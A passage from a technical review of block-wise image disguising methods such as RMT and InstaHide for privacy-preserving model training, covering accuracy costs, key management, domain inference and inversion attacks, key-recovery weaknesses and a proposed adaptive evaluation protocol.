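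A network can learn to undo some of the shuffling. In *Privacy-Preserving Image Classification Using ConvMixer with Adaptative Permutation Matrix*, Qi and co-authors added a layer that learns to put the blocks back in order, which raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 3%. But the provider trains the network and can read that layer, so if it learned the order well, it would reveal part of the key.

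### Choosing the network

In the medical evaluation, VGG and ResNet models lost about the same amount of accuracy with RMT, which gives little support to Gu and Chen's hope that stronger networks would lose less. ResNet34 did about as well as the larger ResNet50 and needed much less computing, so it is a reasonable first choice for classification.

Pretrained vision transformers have lost much less accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Effective Fine-Tuning of Vision Transformers with Low-Rank Adaptation for Privacy-Preserving Image Classification* (2025) reports that accuracy fell only from 98.2% to 96.2% when the whole network was retrained on images encrypted in 16 × 16 blocks. But the photographs had first been enlarged from 32 to 224 pixels across, so each block covered only a little over 2 × 2 of the original pixels. The result is therefore weak evidence of how 16 × 16 blocks would affect accuracy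 on a detailed tissue slide.

Changing the key for every image reduces accuracy more. *Disposable-key-based image encryption for collaborative learning of Vision Transformer* (2024) reports a drop from 97.0% to about 91% on enlarged CIFAR-10 images.

In *Block-Wise Encryption for Reliable Vision Transformer models*, Kiya, Iijima and Nagamori (2023) report no loss of accuracy, with 99.03% on both ordinary and encrypted images, but they applied the key only after training the model on ordinary images.

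### Computing time and overfitting

Disguising the images takes little time compared with training. Rojas and colleagues timed it on the breast tissue slides:

| Block size | RMT, per image | AES, per image |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 74.0 ms | 47.6 ms |
| 16 × 16 | 8.2 ms | 28.1 ms |
| 64 × 64 | 3.7 ms | 26.9 ms |

RMT took 135 seconds for all 1,820 slides with 4 × 4 blocks and 7 seconds with 64 × 64 blocks. Its running time depends mainly on the number of blocks in each image, which drops from 4,096 to 16. If the same pattern holds for 2 × 2 blocks, each image would take about 0.3 seconds, and a million images would take more than three days on one such machine. Faster code could probably make this much shorter. A delay of 0.3 seconds would rarely matter for a single new tissue slide.

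Training took about as many passes through the data as usual. On the breast tissue slides, the loss on the validation images, a measure of error, was lowest after 13 passes with ordinary images and after 14 with RMT in 2 × 2 blocks. But the RMT model's lowest loss was higher, and its loss then rose quickly as the model overfitted, learning peculiarities of the training images that didn't help with new ones. Rojas and colleagues say RMT models begin to overfit earlier and recommend stopping training early. Their standard run of 100 passes would have continued long after this model reached its lowest loss.

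### A procedure for an owner

An owner can find out what a disguise costs on their own images with a fairly small trial:

1. Decide how much accuracy the intended use can afford to lose, and choose a measure that reflects its most serious mistakes. Do this before seeing any results.
2. Train the best available network on ordinary images as a baseline. This has to happen on the owner's own computers, since sending these images to the provider would defeat the purpose. A sample of the collection may be enough. Keep all images of one patient or employee in the same part of the data, so that the model can't score well by recognising people it has already seen.
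3. Disguise the same images with RMT in two or three block sizes, such as 4 × 4, 8 × 8 and 16 × 16, without shuffling. Run these trials locally too, because every extra disguised copy would give the provider more material to study.
4. Train on each version and stop when the loss on the validation images begins to rise. Use those images to choose the block size, and keep the test images for the final comparison.
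5. For segmentation, also score a fixed outline that is the same for every image. If the disguised model barely beats it, the model has learned little about where the object is.
6. Compare the chosen model with the baseline from step 2, even if the disguise requires a different kind of network. Reject the disguise if the loss is greater than the limit set in step 1.

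## Where to keep the key and what stays visible

Once a disguised model is in use, its owner has to decide who or what will disguise new images. It could be the owner's staff, partner organisations with a copy of the key, or a program that does it automatically for anyone who sends a picture. This choice largely determines whether disguising protects the model against domain inference and inversion.

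### When a front end disguises every query

Suppose a firm puts a disguised face classifier behind a web page. A visitor uploads an ordinary photograph, a program on the firm's server (the front end) applies T, and the model D returns its confidences. The visitor never handles a disguised image and in effect uses the classifier

$$f(x) = D(T(x))$$

If D gets 90% of disguised test faces right, f gets 90% of the ordinary versions right, because the calculation is the same.

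The front end disguises whatever the attacker sends, so face images still tend to get the most confident predictions. Domain inference and model inversion therefore work on f much as they would on an undisguised model.

A thief with both the weights and the key can also calculate gradients. If the disguise is RMT without noise, it multiplies the pixel list by one orthogonal matrix Q, and the gradient of the confidence in class c is

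$$\nabla f_c(x) = Q^{\top} \, \nabla D_c(Qx)$$

Multiplying by Qᵀ doesn't shorten the gradient, so the disguise doesn't weaken the signal the attack follows. If the front end adds noise, the same photograph gets slightly different answers each time, and an attacker can average several of them. AES would hinder an attack that searches in small steps, because similar images don't stay similar after encryption.

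This argument follows from the definitions, and the main experiments on disguised models don't test it. Gu and Chen ran ADI against models trained on RMT and NeuraCrypt images, and Sharma and Chen ran a simpler attack against RMT models. Both assumed the attacker lacked the key, so they sent the attacker's images to D undisguised. Their results therefore apply only to services without a public front end. Disguising lowers accuracy and may make the confidences less decisive, so f might still leak somewhat less than an ordinary model, which a direct test could check.

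If the firm restricts the front end to staff with passwords, the password keeps outsiders away just as it would for an undisguised model, and an attacker with a stolen password faces no further obstacle.

### When only the owner can disguise images

If the service accepts only disguised images, an outsider's ordinary photograph reaches D unchanged. D may still give a confident answer, as networks sometimes do for unfamiliar images, but that answer should reveal little about the training data. The amount it reveals depends on the disguise. For example, the model that Kiya and colleagues trained on shuffled pixels still got over a quarter of ordinary images right.

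The owner can disguise each new image locally and send it to the cloud or, as Sharma and Chen note, download the trained model and run it locally. Downloading is usually better for a hospital with a few hundred slides a day, because running a classifier takes far less computing than training one. It also keeps the provider from seeing the new images or the model's predictions for them.

The key should never be on the provider's machines. *Confidential machine learning on untrusted platforms*, a survey, points out that cloud customers can't verifiably stop a provider from accessing their data, and that providers suffer insider attacks.

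When use is limited to the owner, known pairs are most likely to leak from the owner's side, for example through an employee who can open both sets of images, a stolen backup or an infected workstation. *Secure-by-Disguise* considers an attacker with leaked pairs but excludes attacks on the owner's computers, so the owner has to protect those by other means.

### Replacing a leaked key

All the images share one key, so the owner can't replace it for only a few of them. To change the key, the owner has to disguise the whole collection again and train a new model, because the old model doesn't work with the new key.

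Disguising the images takes little time. At the speeds measured in *Secure-by-Disguise*, RMT would disguise 100,000 images in about two hours with 4 × 4 blocks, or 14 minutes with 16 × 16 blocks. Retraining should take about as much computation as the original training, and a hospital would also have to test the new model before doctors could rely on it.

A new key can't protect copies that the provider already has. With the old key, the provider can reverse the disguise on every stored image, and the recovery is exact if the owner added no noise. If the owner then uploads the same images under a new key, the provider has pairs of original and disguised images for the entire collection and can use them to work out the new key. Changing the order of the files wouldn't prevent this, because RMT without noise preserves the distances between images, which the provider could use to match the two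 sets.

If the key leaks to the provider, a new key is useful only for images that the provider has never had, and the owner must not upload the old images again. Replacing the key works better if it leaked to an outsider who has no disguised images. The leaked key is useless with the new model, as long as the owner also shuts down the old one.

### A key shared among hospitals

Several hospitals that each see few cases of a rare disease might train one model together. If they all use the same RMT key, a pattern of pixels gets the same disguise at every hospital, so the network can learn from their combined images as if they had one owner.

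But every hospital can then undo the disguise on any partner's images it obtains, and the provider could get the key from any one careless or dishonest partner. If each of ten hospitals independently had a 2% chance of leaking the key in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18%. Staff at any of the ten could also leak known pairs, and patients could supply copies of their own scans.

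To replace the key, all ten hospitals would have to disguise their images again before the shared model could be retrained. In the meantime, they would have to work without the model or keep using one whose key had leaked.

Giving each hospital its own key would confine a leak to one hospital's images. NeuraCrypt performed almost as well with separate keys when its designers combined two X-ray collections. RMT's performance would probably drop more with a convolutional network, because the same pattern would produce different numbers at each hospital, and the network would have to learn each version from that hospital's images alone. Federated learning avoids a shared key because the images never leave the hospitals. *Secure-by-Disguise* treats it as a complement to disguising because federated learning doesn't protect images that an owner sends to a cloud provider.

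### A public service

A company that analyses pictures for anyone who uploads them needs a front end, and its customers can attack f through it. Disguising can still hide the training images from the cloud provider, but only if the front end runs on the company's own computers. If it runs on the provider's machines, the provider has the key. If the company builds T into a phone app, every customer has a copy of the key, and a skilled customer could extract it.

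If D runs in the cloud, the provider can easily get known pairs even when the front end runs on the company's own computers. Someone at the provider can open a customer account, upload a picture and look for the disguised version that arrives a moment later. They can also choose a picture that makes the key easy to read. For example, if a block X has 255 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, RMT without noise turns it into 255R, which is the secret matrix multiplied by a known number. If the company doesn't shuffle the blocks, one picture made up of such blocks reveals every matrix.

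Replacing the key would help little here, because the provider could repeat the trick the next day. The company can prevent the trick by downloading D and running it alongside the front end, so the provider never receives a customer's image.

### What the disguise leaves in view

Disguising changes pixel values and sometimes block positions, but it leaves a good deal of other information visible:

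| Information | Visible to the cloud provider? | Visible to an outsider limited to queries? |
|---|---|---|
| Image size | Yes | Usually, from the input the service accepts |
| Number of classes | Yes | Yes, if the service returns confidence vectors |
| Number of training images in each class | Yes | No |
| Network architecture | Yes | Only by inference |
| Weights | Yes | No |
| Predictions for new images | Yes, if the model runs in the cloud | Only for the outsider's own queries |

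Sharma and Chen replace the class names with numbers and keep their meaning secret, but the class frequencies can reveal it. If a hospital uploads screening images and 3% of them are in class 1, class 1 probably stands for disease.

In segmentation, the labels reveal much more. Unless the owner shuffles the blocks, the provider receives the exact outline of every polyp or wound. If the owner has included a public dataset, the provider can also use the outlines to match that dataset's disguised images to the published originals, which gives the provider known pairs.

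RMT can also leave a rough version of the picture visible, because it preserves the length of every column in a block, and bright columns are longer than dark ones. Without noise, anyone with a disguised image can calculate these lengths and plot them as shades of grey. For a 256 × 256 image, 2 × 2 blocks give a plot with 128 rows and 256 columns, which is probably enough to recognise a face, while 64 × 64 blocks give only four rows. Shuffling would break up this picture, and strong noise would make it grainier. Neither Sharma and Chen nor *Secure-by-Disguise* reports testing this, so an owner should try it on a few images before uploading any.

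The provider can also see the model's structure, because it trains a standard network and can read every layer and weight. But it does not have the key that connects those weights to ordinary pictures.

### Inferring the structure from outside

An outsider limited to queries can't read the architecture but may be able to infer parts of it. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DREAM*, present an attack for cases where the attacker knows the model's classes but doesn't have its training data. It works as follows:

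1. Collect images of those classes in several styles, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches.
2. Train thousands of small networks on them, varying nine attributes such as the number of layers and the training method.
3. Send the same 100 images to every network and record the confidences.
4. Train another network to predict the attributes from the confidences, while removing differences that come only from the style of the training images.
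5. Send the 100 images to the target model and predict its attributes from the answers.

Across seven test collections, DREAM identified nine model attributes with an average accuracy of 48% to 57%, compared with 40% for random guessing. It was best at detecting batch normalisation, a common step that rescales signals inside a network, with up to 91% accuracy compared with 50% for guessing. It picked the correct number of convolutional layers from three options only 38% to 44% of the time.

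Even this partial knowledge can help an attacker copy a model. Li and colleagues tried to copy a digit classifier using only its answers. The copy reached 63% accuracy with the structure DREAM had inferred, 46% with a random structure and 68% with the true one. However, preparing the attack required training 13,000 networks, which took about 45 days on one graphics processor.

Li and colleagues didn't test DREAM on disguised models. If a public front end applies T, DREAM should work about as well as on any other classifier, and an attacker could use domain inference to find the classes DREAM needs. If only the owner can disguise images, the 100 test images reach D undisguised, and it is unclear whether D's answers would still reveal its structure. An owner shouldn't rely on this uncertainty, because an attacker could try training the reference networks on images disguised with random keys.

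### Hiding the weights in memory

Stopping others from copying the weights off a rented machine is a separate problem. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) addresses it for large language models on graphics processors. It defends against attackers who copy raw memory or tap the connection between the main processor and the graphics processor. These attacks normally work because software stores weights in long, continuous stretches and in a predictable order, which makes the pieces easy to reassemble.

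CloakLM loads the layers in random order, scatters the weights across memory and fills the connection with extra traffic. In two models, the share of weight memory stored contiguously fell from over 90% to below 3%. Jain and colleagues reassembled up to 11 gigabytes of an unprotected model from copied memory in about eight hours, but couldn't reassemble even 64 megabytes of a protected one in the same time. Scattering the weights took about 1.5 seconds per graphics processor and didn't measurably slow the model's answers, but the extra traffic added about 1.1 seconds of loading time per gigabyte.

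Jain and colleagues designed CloakLM to make theft harder, not impossible, and they assume that the attacker may already know the model's architecture. They also trust the software on the machine that runs the model, so CloakLM wouldn't stop a cloud provider that trains D itself. It could help an owner who rents a machine to run a finished model and worries about other customers or someone tampering with the hardware. A thief who copied D would still need the key to use it on ordinary images. But if the front end runs on the same machine, the key is also in that machine's memory, and CloakLM scatters only the model's weights, not the key.

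## Testing a disguised model against domain inference and inversion

A disguised model D still gives an answer when someone sends it an ordinary image. If that answer depends on what D learned, an outsider might use it for domain inference or inversion without finding the key. Between 2019 and 2023, Chen and co-authors tested disguised models against three attacks. The disguises blocked or weakened all three, but the attacker always treated D as an ordinary model. The tests did not cover attackers who know about the disguise, who have better options.

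### The class-membership attack

Sharma and Chen designed the class-membership attack to test whether a model's training data included a particular class of images, such as photographs of one person. The attacker submits images of that class and counts how often the model returns each label. A model that learned the class should give most of the images the same label, while a model that didn't should spread them across many labels. The attacker doesn't need confidence scores or the meaning of any label, so the attack also works on a service that returns only the top label.

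Sharma and Chen measure the concentration of the labels by the Fano factor, the variance of the label counts divided by their mean. If n_j images get label j and there are k labels,

$$F = \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} n_j, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} (n_j - \mu)^2$$

With 100 images and ten labels, the mean count is 10. If every image gets the same label, the variance is (90² + 9 × 10²)/10 = 900, so the Fano factor is 90. Other patterns give much lower values:

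| How the model labels 100 images | Fano factor |
|---|---|
| All get the same label | 90 |
| 80 get one label and the rest are spread evenly | about 54 |
| Every label is a random guess | about 0.9 on average |
| Each label gets exactly ten images | 0 |

The highest possible value grows with the number of images, so an attacker who compares two classes should submit equally many images of each.

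Sharma and Chen tested the attack on models for MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and LFW faces, with and without RMT. They submitted undisguised images from classes in each model's own dataset and in a different dataset, which for the digit model contained items of clothing.

On the ordinary models, the Fano factors of the two groups differed clearly, with a p-value of at most 0.001. Chance alone would produce a difference this large at most once in a thousand tries. On the disguised models, the averages differed only slightly, with a p-value above 0.5.

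A p-value above 0.5 doesn't prove that the two groups are the same, especially when the datasets had only 10 or 12 classes each. With ten classes per group, a standard t-test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations and would often miss a smaller one. A difference that small wouldn't reveal whether one person was in the training set, but an attacker who averaged over hundreds of classes might be able to use it to identify the domain.

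On the other hand, the comparison was easy for the attacker. If an attacker can't use a disguised digit model's answers to tell digits from clothing, such answers are unlikely to help tell an employee from a stranger.

The result also depends on the disguise. The CIFAR-10 model that Kiya and colleagues trained on images with shuffled pixels still classified 27.8% of ordinary images correctly. If the errors were spread evenly, 100 ordinary images of one class would give a Fano factor of about 4, well above the 0.9 expected from guessing. The test takes only a few minutes and needs no special software, so an owner can run it on any disguised model before relying on that model.

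### GDI against RMT and InstaHide

GDI ranks candidate datasets by how much the target model disturbs a GAN trained on each one. Gu and Chen repeated their GDI experiments on models trained on images disguised with either RMT or InstaHide. For RMT, they divided each image into four large blocks and added no noise. For InstaHide, they used k = 2, blending each private image with one other. They did not disguise the attacker's candidate datasets.

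Both disguises significantly lowered the NDCG score for the top place in the ranking, and the scores varied widely between repeated runs. Gu and Chen take this variation as a sign of strong protection.

The scores appear only in a chart, without the score of a random ranking for comparison. That baseline matters because a random ranking doesn't score zero. Suppose the seven candidates have relevance scores spaced evenly from 100 down to 0. An attacker who picks the top candidate at random would average 0.5. A score near 0.5 would therefore mean that the attacker had learned nothing, but a reader who expected zero might mistake it for partial success.

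The scores could vary this widely for two reasons. The attack may have been reduced to guessing, so that it ranked a good candidate first in some runs and a bad one in others. Or, because Gu and Chen drew a new random split of the data for each of their ten repetitions, some of the disguised models may leak their domain while others don't. An owner deploys only one model and would want to know whether it leaks. Publishing the ten scores separately and attacking each model several times would help tell the two explanations apart.

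The InstaHide result is harder to explain than the RMT one. Models trained on InstaHide's blends can still classify ordinary small photographs, so they should have given GDI some usable information. One possible reason GDI did poorly is that Gu and Chen chose the blending partners at random from the candidate datasets. The target model was therefore trained on pictures from the other domains too, which may have made the domains harder to tell apart. An owner who chose the partners from ImageNet instead might get less protection.

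An attacker could also blend the candidate images and flip their signs in the same way before using them, since InstaHide's encoding needs no secret.

### ADI against RMT and NeuraCrypt

Gu and Chen later ran ADI, the attack that searches a pool of images class by class, against models disguised with RMT and NeuraCrypt. They left out InstaHide because other researchers had broken it. The hidden training sets were the same five mixtures of ten classes they had used to test ADI on ordinary models, and the attacker's pool was again undisguised.

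As before, they used ADI's selections as auxiliary data for the 2015 inversion method and scored the reconstructions with the target model. Both disguises significantly reduced the share of reconstructions that the model assigned to the intended class. They also lowered the models' accuracy on their proper task by up to 7%.

This measure combines two steps that can fail separately. ADI may have selected the wrong classes, or it may have selected the right ones and the inversion may have failed because an ordinary image is a poor starting point for a search against D. In the second case, the attacker would still have learned the domain. Gu and Chen could have distinguished these cases by measuring how far the selected images were from the hidden ones, as they did for the ordinary models, but they report only the inversion scores and the loss of accuracy for the disguised models.

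Gu and colleagues later introduced LDI, the attack based on hypothesis testing, and they mention no test on disguised models in their abstract. LDI would have the same disadvantage as ADI if its pool contained only ordinary images.

### The argument that reconstructions stay disguised

Sharma and Chen did not run an inversion attack on their models. They argue that owners need not worry about inversion, because any image reconstructed from D would be disguised, and an attacker without the key couldn't connect it to an original. Gu and Chen similarly write that inversion no longer works on models trained with RMT or InstaHide, although their experiments with those models cover only GDI.

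Later work on DisguisedNets has concentrated on a different threat. The only attack in *Secure-by-Disguise*, taken from the DisguisedNets article, estimates the secret matrices from known pairs instead of reconstructing images from the model. Among these studies, only the ADI experiment measures inversion on disguised models.

The inversion scores are hard to interpret as a measure of privacy because D was also used to score the reconstructions. A low score means the search, starting from an average of ordinary images, often failed to reach the intended class. A stronger search with access to the weights could probably reach that class more often, as optimisers usually can, which would raise the score even if the images resembled nothing in the training set.

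The argument that reconstructions stay disguised is correct for an attacker who only searches for inputs to D. How much protection this gives depends on what else the attacker has.

**The provider that trained D** already stores the disguised training images, so it can skip the model and study them directly.

**A company that only runs the finished model** has more to gain. An owner might train D with one provider and rent a server from another to use it. The second company holds D's weights and receives a stream of disguised queries, but it has never had the training images. It could attack in three steps:

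1. Save the disguised queries until there are enough to train a GAN. A hospital that sends 200 slides a day would supply 73,000 in a year.
2. Train the GAN on them, so that its generator produces new disguised images.
3. Run the usual inversion search with this generator, looking for the latent code that gives D the highest confidence in a chosen class.

Using the disguised queries to attack the model is ordinary model inversion with excellent auxiliary data, since the queries come from the same source as the training images and carry the same disguise. The main doubt is whether a GAN can imitate disguised images well, because most generators are convolutional and, like convolutional classifiers, may struggle when each block follows a different pattern.

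If the search succeeded, it would produce an approximate disguised training image, for example of one employee. With small RMT blocks and no noise, the attacker might then recognise the face from the column lengths alone. With other settings, the attacker would first have to undo more of the disguise.

**An outsider without any disguised images** can't train such a generator and has to find a way to turn ordinary images into ones D recognises, which amounts to looking for the key.

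### Searching for the key through the model's answers

The outsider could disguise a set of public images with a trial key and submit them to D. If the trial key is close to the real one and the images resemble the training data, D should classify them confidently and mostly give images of the same class the same label. The outsider could then adjust the trial key to strengthen this pattern.

Sharma and Chen analyze security only against an attacker who tries the possible keys one by one. They calculate that a single block has on the order of 2^(hm) candidate matrices, where h is the number of bits per value and m is the width of the matrix. For a 4 × 4 matrix with 32-bit values, that is about 2¹²⁸, far too many to try.

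But an attacker doesn't need the exact matrix. An orthogonal 2 × 2 matrix is a rotation, with or without a reflection. If the attacker's angle is wrong by 10 degrees, every column in the block is displaced by only 17% of its length, and D may well tolerate that. Trying every whole degree, with and without the reflection, takes 720 attempts for one block.

The difficulty is that D judges all the blocks together. An orthogonal matrix of width m has m(m − 1)/2 numbers that can vary freely, which gives these totals for the whole key of a greyscale image:

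| Image and block size | Blocks | Free numbers in the key |
|---|---|---|
| 36 × 36 pixels, 2 × 2 blocks | 324 | 324 |
| 36 × 36 pixels, 18 × 18 blocks | 4 | 612 |
| 256 × 256 pixels, 4 × 4 blocks | 4,096 | 24,576 |

Even the largest total is small compared with the millions of weights that ordinary training adjusts. A thief with D's weights could calculate how a small change to each of these numbers would affect the confidences, then improve all the numbers at once.

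Whether such a search would succeed is uncertain for several reasons:

- When nearly all the blocks are wrong, correcting one of them may hardly change D's answers, so the search may have nothing to follow at the start.
- Some wrong keys may make D confident about every image. The attacker can guard against this by requiring different labels for different classes, but that works best with labelled images close to the hidden classes.
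- Each matrix may or may not include a reflection, and the search can't move gradually from one case to the other.
- If the owner shuffled the blocks, the attacker also has to find their order, which again can't be adjusted in small steps.

AES would stop this kind of search. A key with one wrong bit produces output as different from the correct output as any other wrong key does, so the attacker couldn't tell when a guess was close.

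An attacker who can only query the model would have a much harder time than one who has stolen the weights. In the smallest example above, the attacker could estimate the effect of each number by changing one at a time, which takes 325 queries per image. With 100 images, each step of the search would use 32,500 queries, and 100 steps would use more than three million. Better estimation methods could reduce this, but the traffic would probably still stand out on a private service.

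None of these studies of disguised models reports such a search. The closest published attack is on a different defence, in which the owner trains a model to work on authorised images and fail on others. *Jailbreaking the Non Transferable Barrier via Test Time Data Disguising* (2025) introduces JailNTL, which uses the model's outputs to learn how to alter unauthorised images, without changing the model. The altered images resemble authorised ones but keep the content that identifies their class. With 1% of the authorised samples and no access to the weights, JailNTL raised accuracy on unauthorised images by up to 55.7%.

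JailNTL shows that a model's outputs can help an attacker find a transformation that gets past a restriction on its inputs, but it doesn't show that this would work on RMT. JailNTL's attacker has some authorised samples, which for a disguised model would be disguised images. The outsider has no such images, but the company that only runs the finished model does, so the company is more likely to succeed with this kind of method.

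### What a provider could learn from the images alone

A provider that stores the disguised training images can attempt domain inference without querying D. RMT without noise preserves the distance between any two images, so the simplest approach doesn't require the key. The provider could calculate the distances between many pairs of stored images and compare their distribution with that of each candidate dataset. Images of white digits on black would probably give a quite different distribution from photographs of tissue.

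As a second approach, the provider could disguise each candidate dataset with thousands of random keys, train a network to identify which dataset an image came from, and apply the network to the stored images. Since every training example has a different key, the network would have to rely on features that survive under all the keys.

Sharma and Chen ran a related but much weaker test. They trained a network, which they call a DNN examiner, on the original images and had it classify the disguised ones. It did badly on all three datasets under most settings, which they count as high visual privacy. But its failure was predictable because it had never seen a disguised image. An attacker would train an examiner on disguised public images.

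Yala and colleagues tested NeuraCrypt against an attacker who knew about the disguise, had no known pairs, and trained a copy of the secret network. They took the best copy and trained a classifier on its output to detect another condition, oedema. If the copy were accurate enough, that classifier would also work on the hospital's encodings and reveal a diagnosis the hospital had not published.

Copying the key failed against NeuraCrypt but partly succeeded against a linear encoder, so owners who use RMT may also be at risk. But RMT uses a separate matrix for each position, so the attacker would have more matrices to estimate and fewer examples for each. A provider with tens of thousands of disguised images might still have enough examples. With even a rough copy of the key, it could disguise its own candidate images and run GDI, ADI or inversion much as it would on an ordinary model.

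### Why an unaware attacker proves little

The attacks with ordinary images all failed essentially because D does not recognise such images. The owner could have predicted this from the way D was trained, but the experiments are useful confirmation because some disguises leave a model partly able to recognise ordinary images. The experiments also suggest that RMT would stop a thief who downloads a model, knows nothing about its history and runs a standard attack.

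The experiments can't show how well the defence would hold up if the attacker changed the part of the attack that failed. A small change, such as disguising the candidate images with a trial key, might be enough to defeat it.

Knowing how a method works doesn't necessarily help an attacker break it. The design of AES is public, and people trust it because specialists who knew exactly how it worked have spent decades trying to break it. RMT has had few such attempts, mostly by its own designers. Trying random keys doesn't help against learnable encryption either, since one of the models that Kiya and colleagues tested did hardly better with a wrong key than with none. But this shows only that a single guess is useless, while the attacker described above would improve the guess step by step.

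Even an attack on the right problem can fail if it uses the wrong tools. Huang and colleagues noted that recovering InstaHide's images was a form of phase retrieval, which means reconstructing a signal from only the sizes of its measurements. Classical methods had failed, but neural networks that outside researchers trained for the task succeeded.

### A fair adaptive test

A fair test would give the attacker everything except the key and would check that the attack works when it should. Owners or researchers could run it as follows:

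1. Write down what the attacker has. For an outsider, this might be query access and public images. For a company that runs the model, it would be D's weights and a number of disguised images. In every case, include the disguising code, the block size, the noise level and whether the owner shuffled the blocks.
2. Run the attack with the real key, so that it faces D(T(x)). This gives the ceiling. If the attack fails even here, it is too weak to test the disguise.
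3. Run it with a random wrong key that stays fixed. This gives the floor, the score that an attacker gets without learning anything about the disguise.
4. Let the attacker adapt. An outsider should search for the key through D's answers. An attacker with disguised images should also train a generator on them, try to copy the key and compare distances with the candidate datasets. Repeat this with 10, 1,000 and 10,000 disguised images.
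5. Score domain inference by how often the attacker names the right dataset, and compare this with chance, which is one in seven for seven candidates. Include medical or other specialised images if the real model uses them.
6. Score inversion with a judge other than D. The attacker should first undo the disguise as well as possible, and the judge should then compare the result with real training images of the same person or class.
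7. Use several keys and several trained models, and report each result as well as the average. A disguise that protects nine models out of ten leaves one owner exposed.

The ceiling and the floor make it possible to say how much of the key's value the attacker has recovered:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{A_{\text{adaptive}} - A_{\text{floor}}}{A_{\text{key}} - A_{\text{floor}}}$$

where each A is the attack's success rate. Suppose inversion gives a recognisable likeness for 60% of people with the real key, 5% with a fixed wrong key and 16% after the attacker searches for the key. The search has then recovered 11 of a possible 55 percentage points, or 20%.

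Because the owner has the key, they can measure the ceiling and the floor in a few days with existing attack software. The adaptive step takes more skill and is best done by people who didn't design the disguise. Their result is a lower bound on the leakage, since a better attack could recover more.

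## Trying to undo a block disguise

An attacker can try to recover the key to a block disguise without relying on the model's answers. A cloud provider can study the disguised images, and an attacker who has some original images and their disguised versions can compare the two.

### Why the number of possible keys proves little

Sharma and Chen extend their count of possible matrices from a single block to a whole image. Suppose the owner cuts an image m pixels wide into r × r blocks and stores values with h bits. They put the number of possible keys, including the order of the blocks, at about

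$$(r^2)! \times 2^{hmr}$$

For a 28 × 28 digit image split into 16 blocks, with 32-bit values, there are about 2 × 10¹³ possible block orders and 2³⁵⁸⁴ possible sets of matrices for each order, too many combinations for any computer to try.

Multiplying the possibilities makes sense only if the attacker has to guess the whole key at once. A lock with four number wheels has 10,000 settings, but a thief who can feel each wheel click into place needs at most 40 tries. If the owner doesn't shuffle the blocks, an attacker can work on one block position at a time and tell from the pixel values when a guess is close. The right matrix gives values between 0 and 255 that mostly change gradually, while a wrong one often gives negative values or stripes.

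The formula also overstates the number of possible small matrices. For a 2 × 2 block with 32-bit values, it gives 2⁶⁴, but each matrix is determined by an angle and a possible reflection, so there are only about 2³³. Trying every angle to the nearest degree, with and without reflection, takes 720 guesses per block, or about 12 million for a 256 × 256 image, which an ordinary laptop could try quickly.

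### Reading small matrices from averages

With 2 × 2 blocks, an attacker may not need to guess at all. In most collections of pictures, a pixel and the one below it have nearly the same average brightness. Suppose both average 100 at some position. Every image gets the same matrix there, so with the matrix from the earlier example, the disguised columns average

$$R \begin{pmatrix} 100 \\ 100 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 100 \\ 100 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -20 \\ 140 \end{pmatrix}$$

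On a graph, the point (100, 100) lies at 45 degrees and (−20, 140) at about 98 degrees, so the attacker can correctly conclude that the matrix rotates columns by about 53 degrees. If the two pixels really averaged 100 and 104, the estimate would be off by only about one degree.

A matrix with a reflection would also fit this average. But an attacker who picks the wrong matrix only swaps the top and bottom rows of the block. With blocks two pixels high, almost anyone could still recognise a face in the picture.

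The optional noise doesn't prevent this. Noise between 0 and 25 adds 12.5 to both averages, which leaves the direction unchanged. For handwritten digits, it even helps the attacker, because a block that is black in every image would otherwise give zeros and reveal nothing about its matrix. Shuffling doesn't prevent it either, because the owner uses the same order for every image, so the block in the top left corner always comes from the same place and has the same matrix.

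Larger blocks are harder to undo this way. The average of a column of eight pixels reveals only one of the eight directions that define the matrix. The attacker could look for more directions in how the columns vary, because brightness usually varies most, followed by gradual changes from top to bottom. Public images would show what pattern to expect. Fine detail would be hard to recover, and the rough picture drawn from the preserved column lengths also gets coarser as the blocks grow.

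Sharma and Chen rule out this attack by assuming that the attacker has no prior knowledge of the images, but the attacker only needs to know that they are pictures. Neither the 2019 experiments nor *Secure-by-Disguise* include the attack, so how well it works on real collections is unknown. Before choosing 2 × 2 blocks for their accuracy, it would be wise for an owner to try the attack on their own disguised images, which takes only a few lines of code.

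### Jigsaws and repeated blocks

If the owner shuffled the blocks, the attacker also has to put them back in order. Chuman and Kiya (2022), in *Security Evaluation of Block-based Image Encryption for Vision Transformer*, treated this as a jigsaw puzzle, with each block as a piece, and ran puzzle-solving programs on encrypted images. These programs look for pieces whose edges match. According to Kiya and colleagues, extended versions can handle pieces that the owner has also rotated, flipped, recoloured or turned into negatives. The puzzle gets much harder when the blocks are small and numerous, or when the image is greyscale.

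*A Jigsaw Puzzle Solver-based Attack on Block-wise Image Encryption for Privacy-preserving DNNs* (2022) attacks a disguise that shuffles both the blocks of an image and the pixels inside each block. The attack first restores the inside of the blocks and then reassembles them. The second step is easier, since jigsaw solvers can readily restore an image when only the order of its 14 × 14 blocks has changed. The test images were CIFAR-10 photographs enlarged from 32 to 224 pixels across. Enlarging makes a picture smoother, so the edges of neighboring blocks probably matched better than they would in a detailed photograph of the same size.

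RMT blocks don't have matching edges, but the edges match again once an attacker has estimated the matrices. Unlike someone solving a single puzzle, the attacker also has thousands of pictures cut and shuffled in the same way. Two blocks that belong side by side will match in nearly all of them, so the attacker can use the other pictures to rule out chance matches. Small blocks and greyscale images therefore probably hinder the attacker less than they would with a single image.

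AES prevents an attacker from improving a guess gradually, but the attacker can still see the repeats that DisguisedNets needs for learning. In a collection of handwritten digits, the most frequent encrypted value at a position is very likely the all-black block. The attacker can colour every such block black and the rest white. With 4 × 4 blocks, this turns each digit into a 7 × 7 grid, which is enough to tell many 1s from 0s. An attacker with a known pair also learns what each of its encrypted blocks stands for wherever the same value appears at the same position. Neither method reveals the AES key, and both are of little use for photographs, where blocks seldom repeat exactly.

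### What a failed examiner proves

Sharma and Chen wanted a measure of whether a person could recognise anything in a disguised image. Earlier work had measured the average difference between original and protected pixels, but images with a large difference can still be easy to recognise. They therefore replaced the human observer with the DNN examiner, the classifier trained on ordinary images. Their measure is

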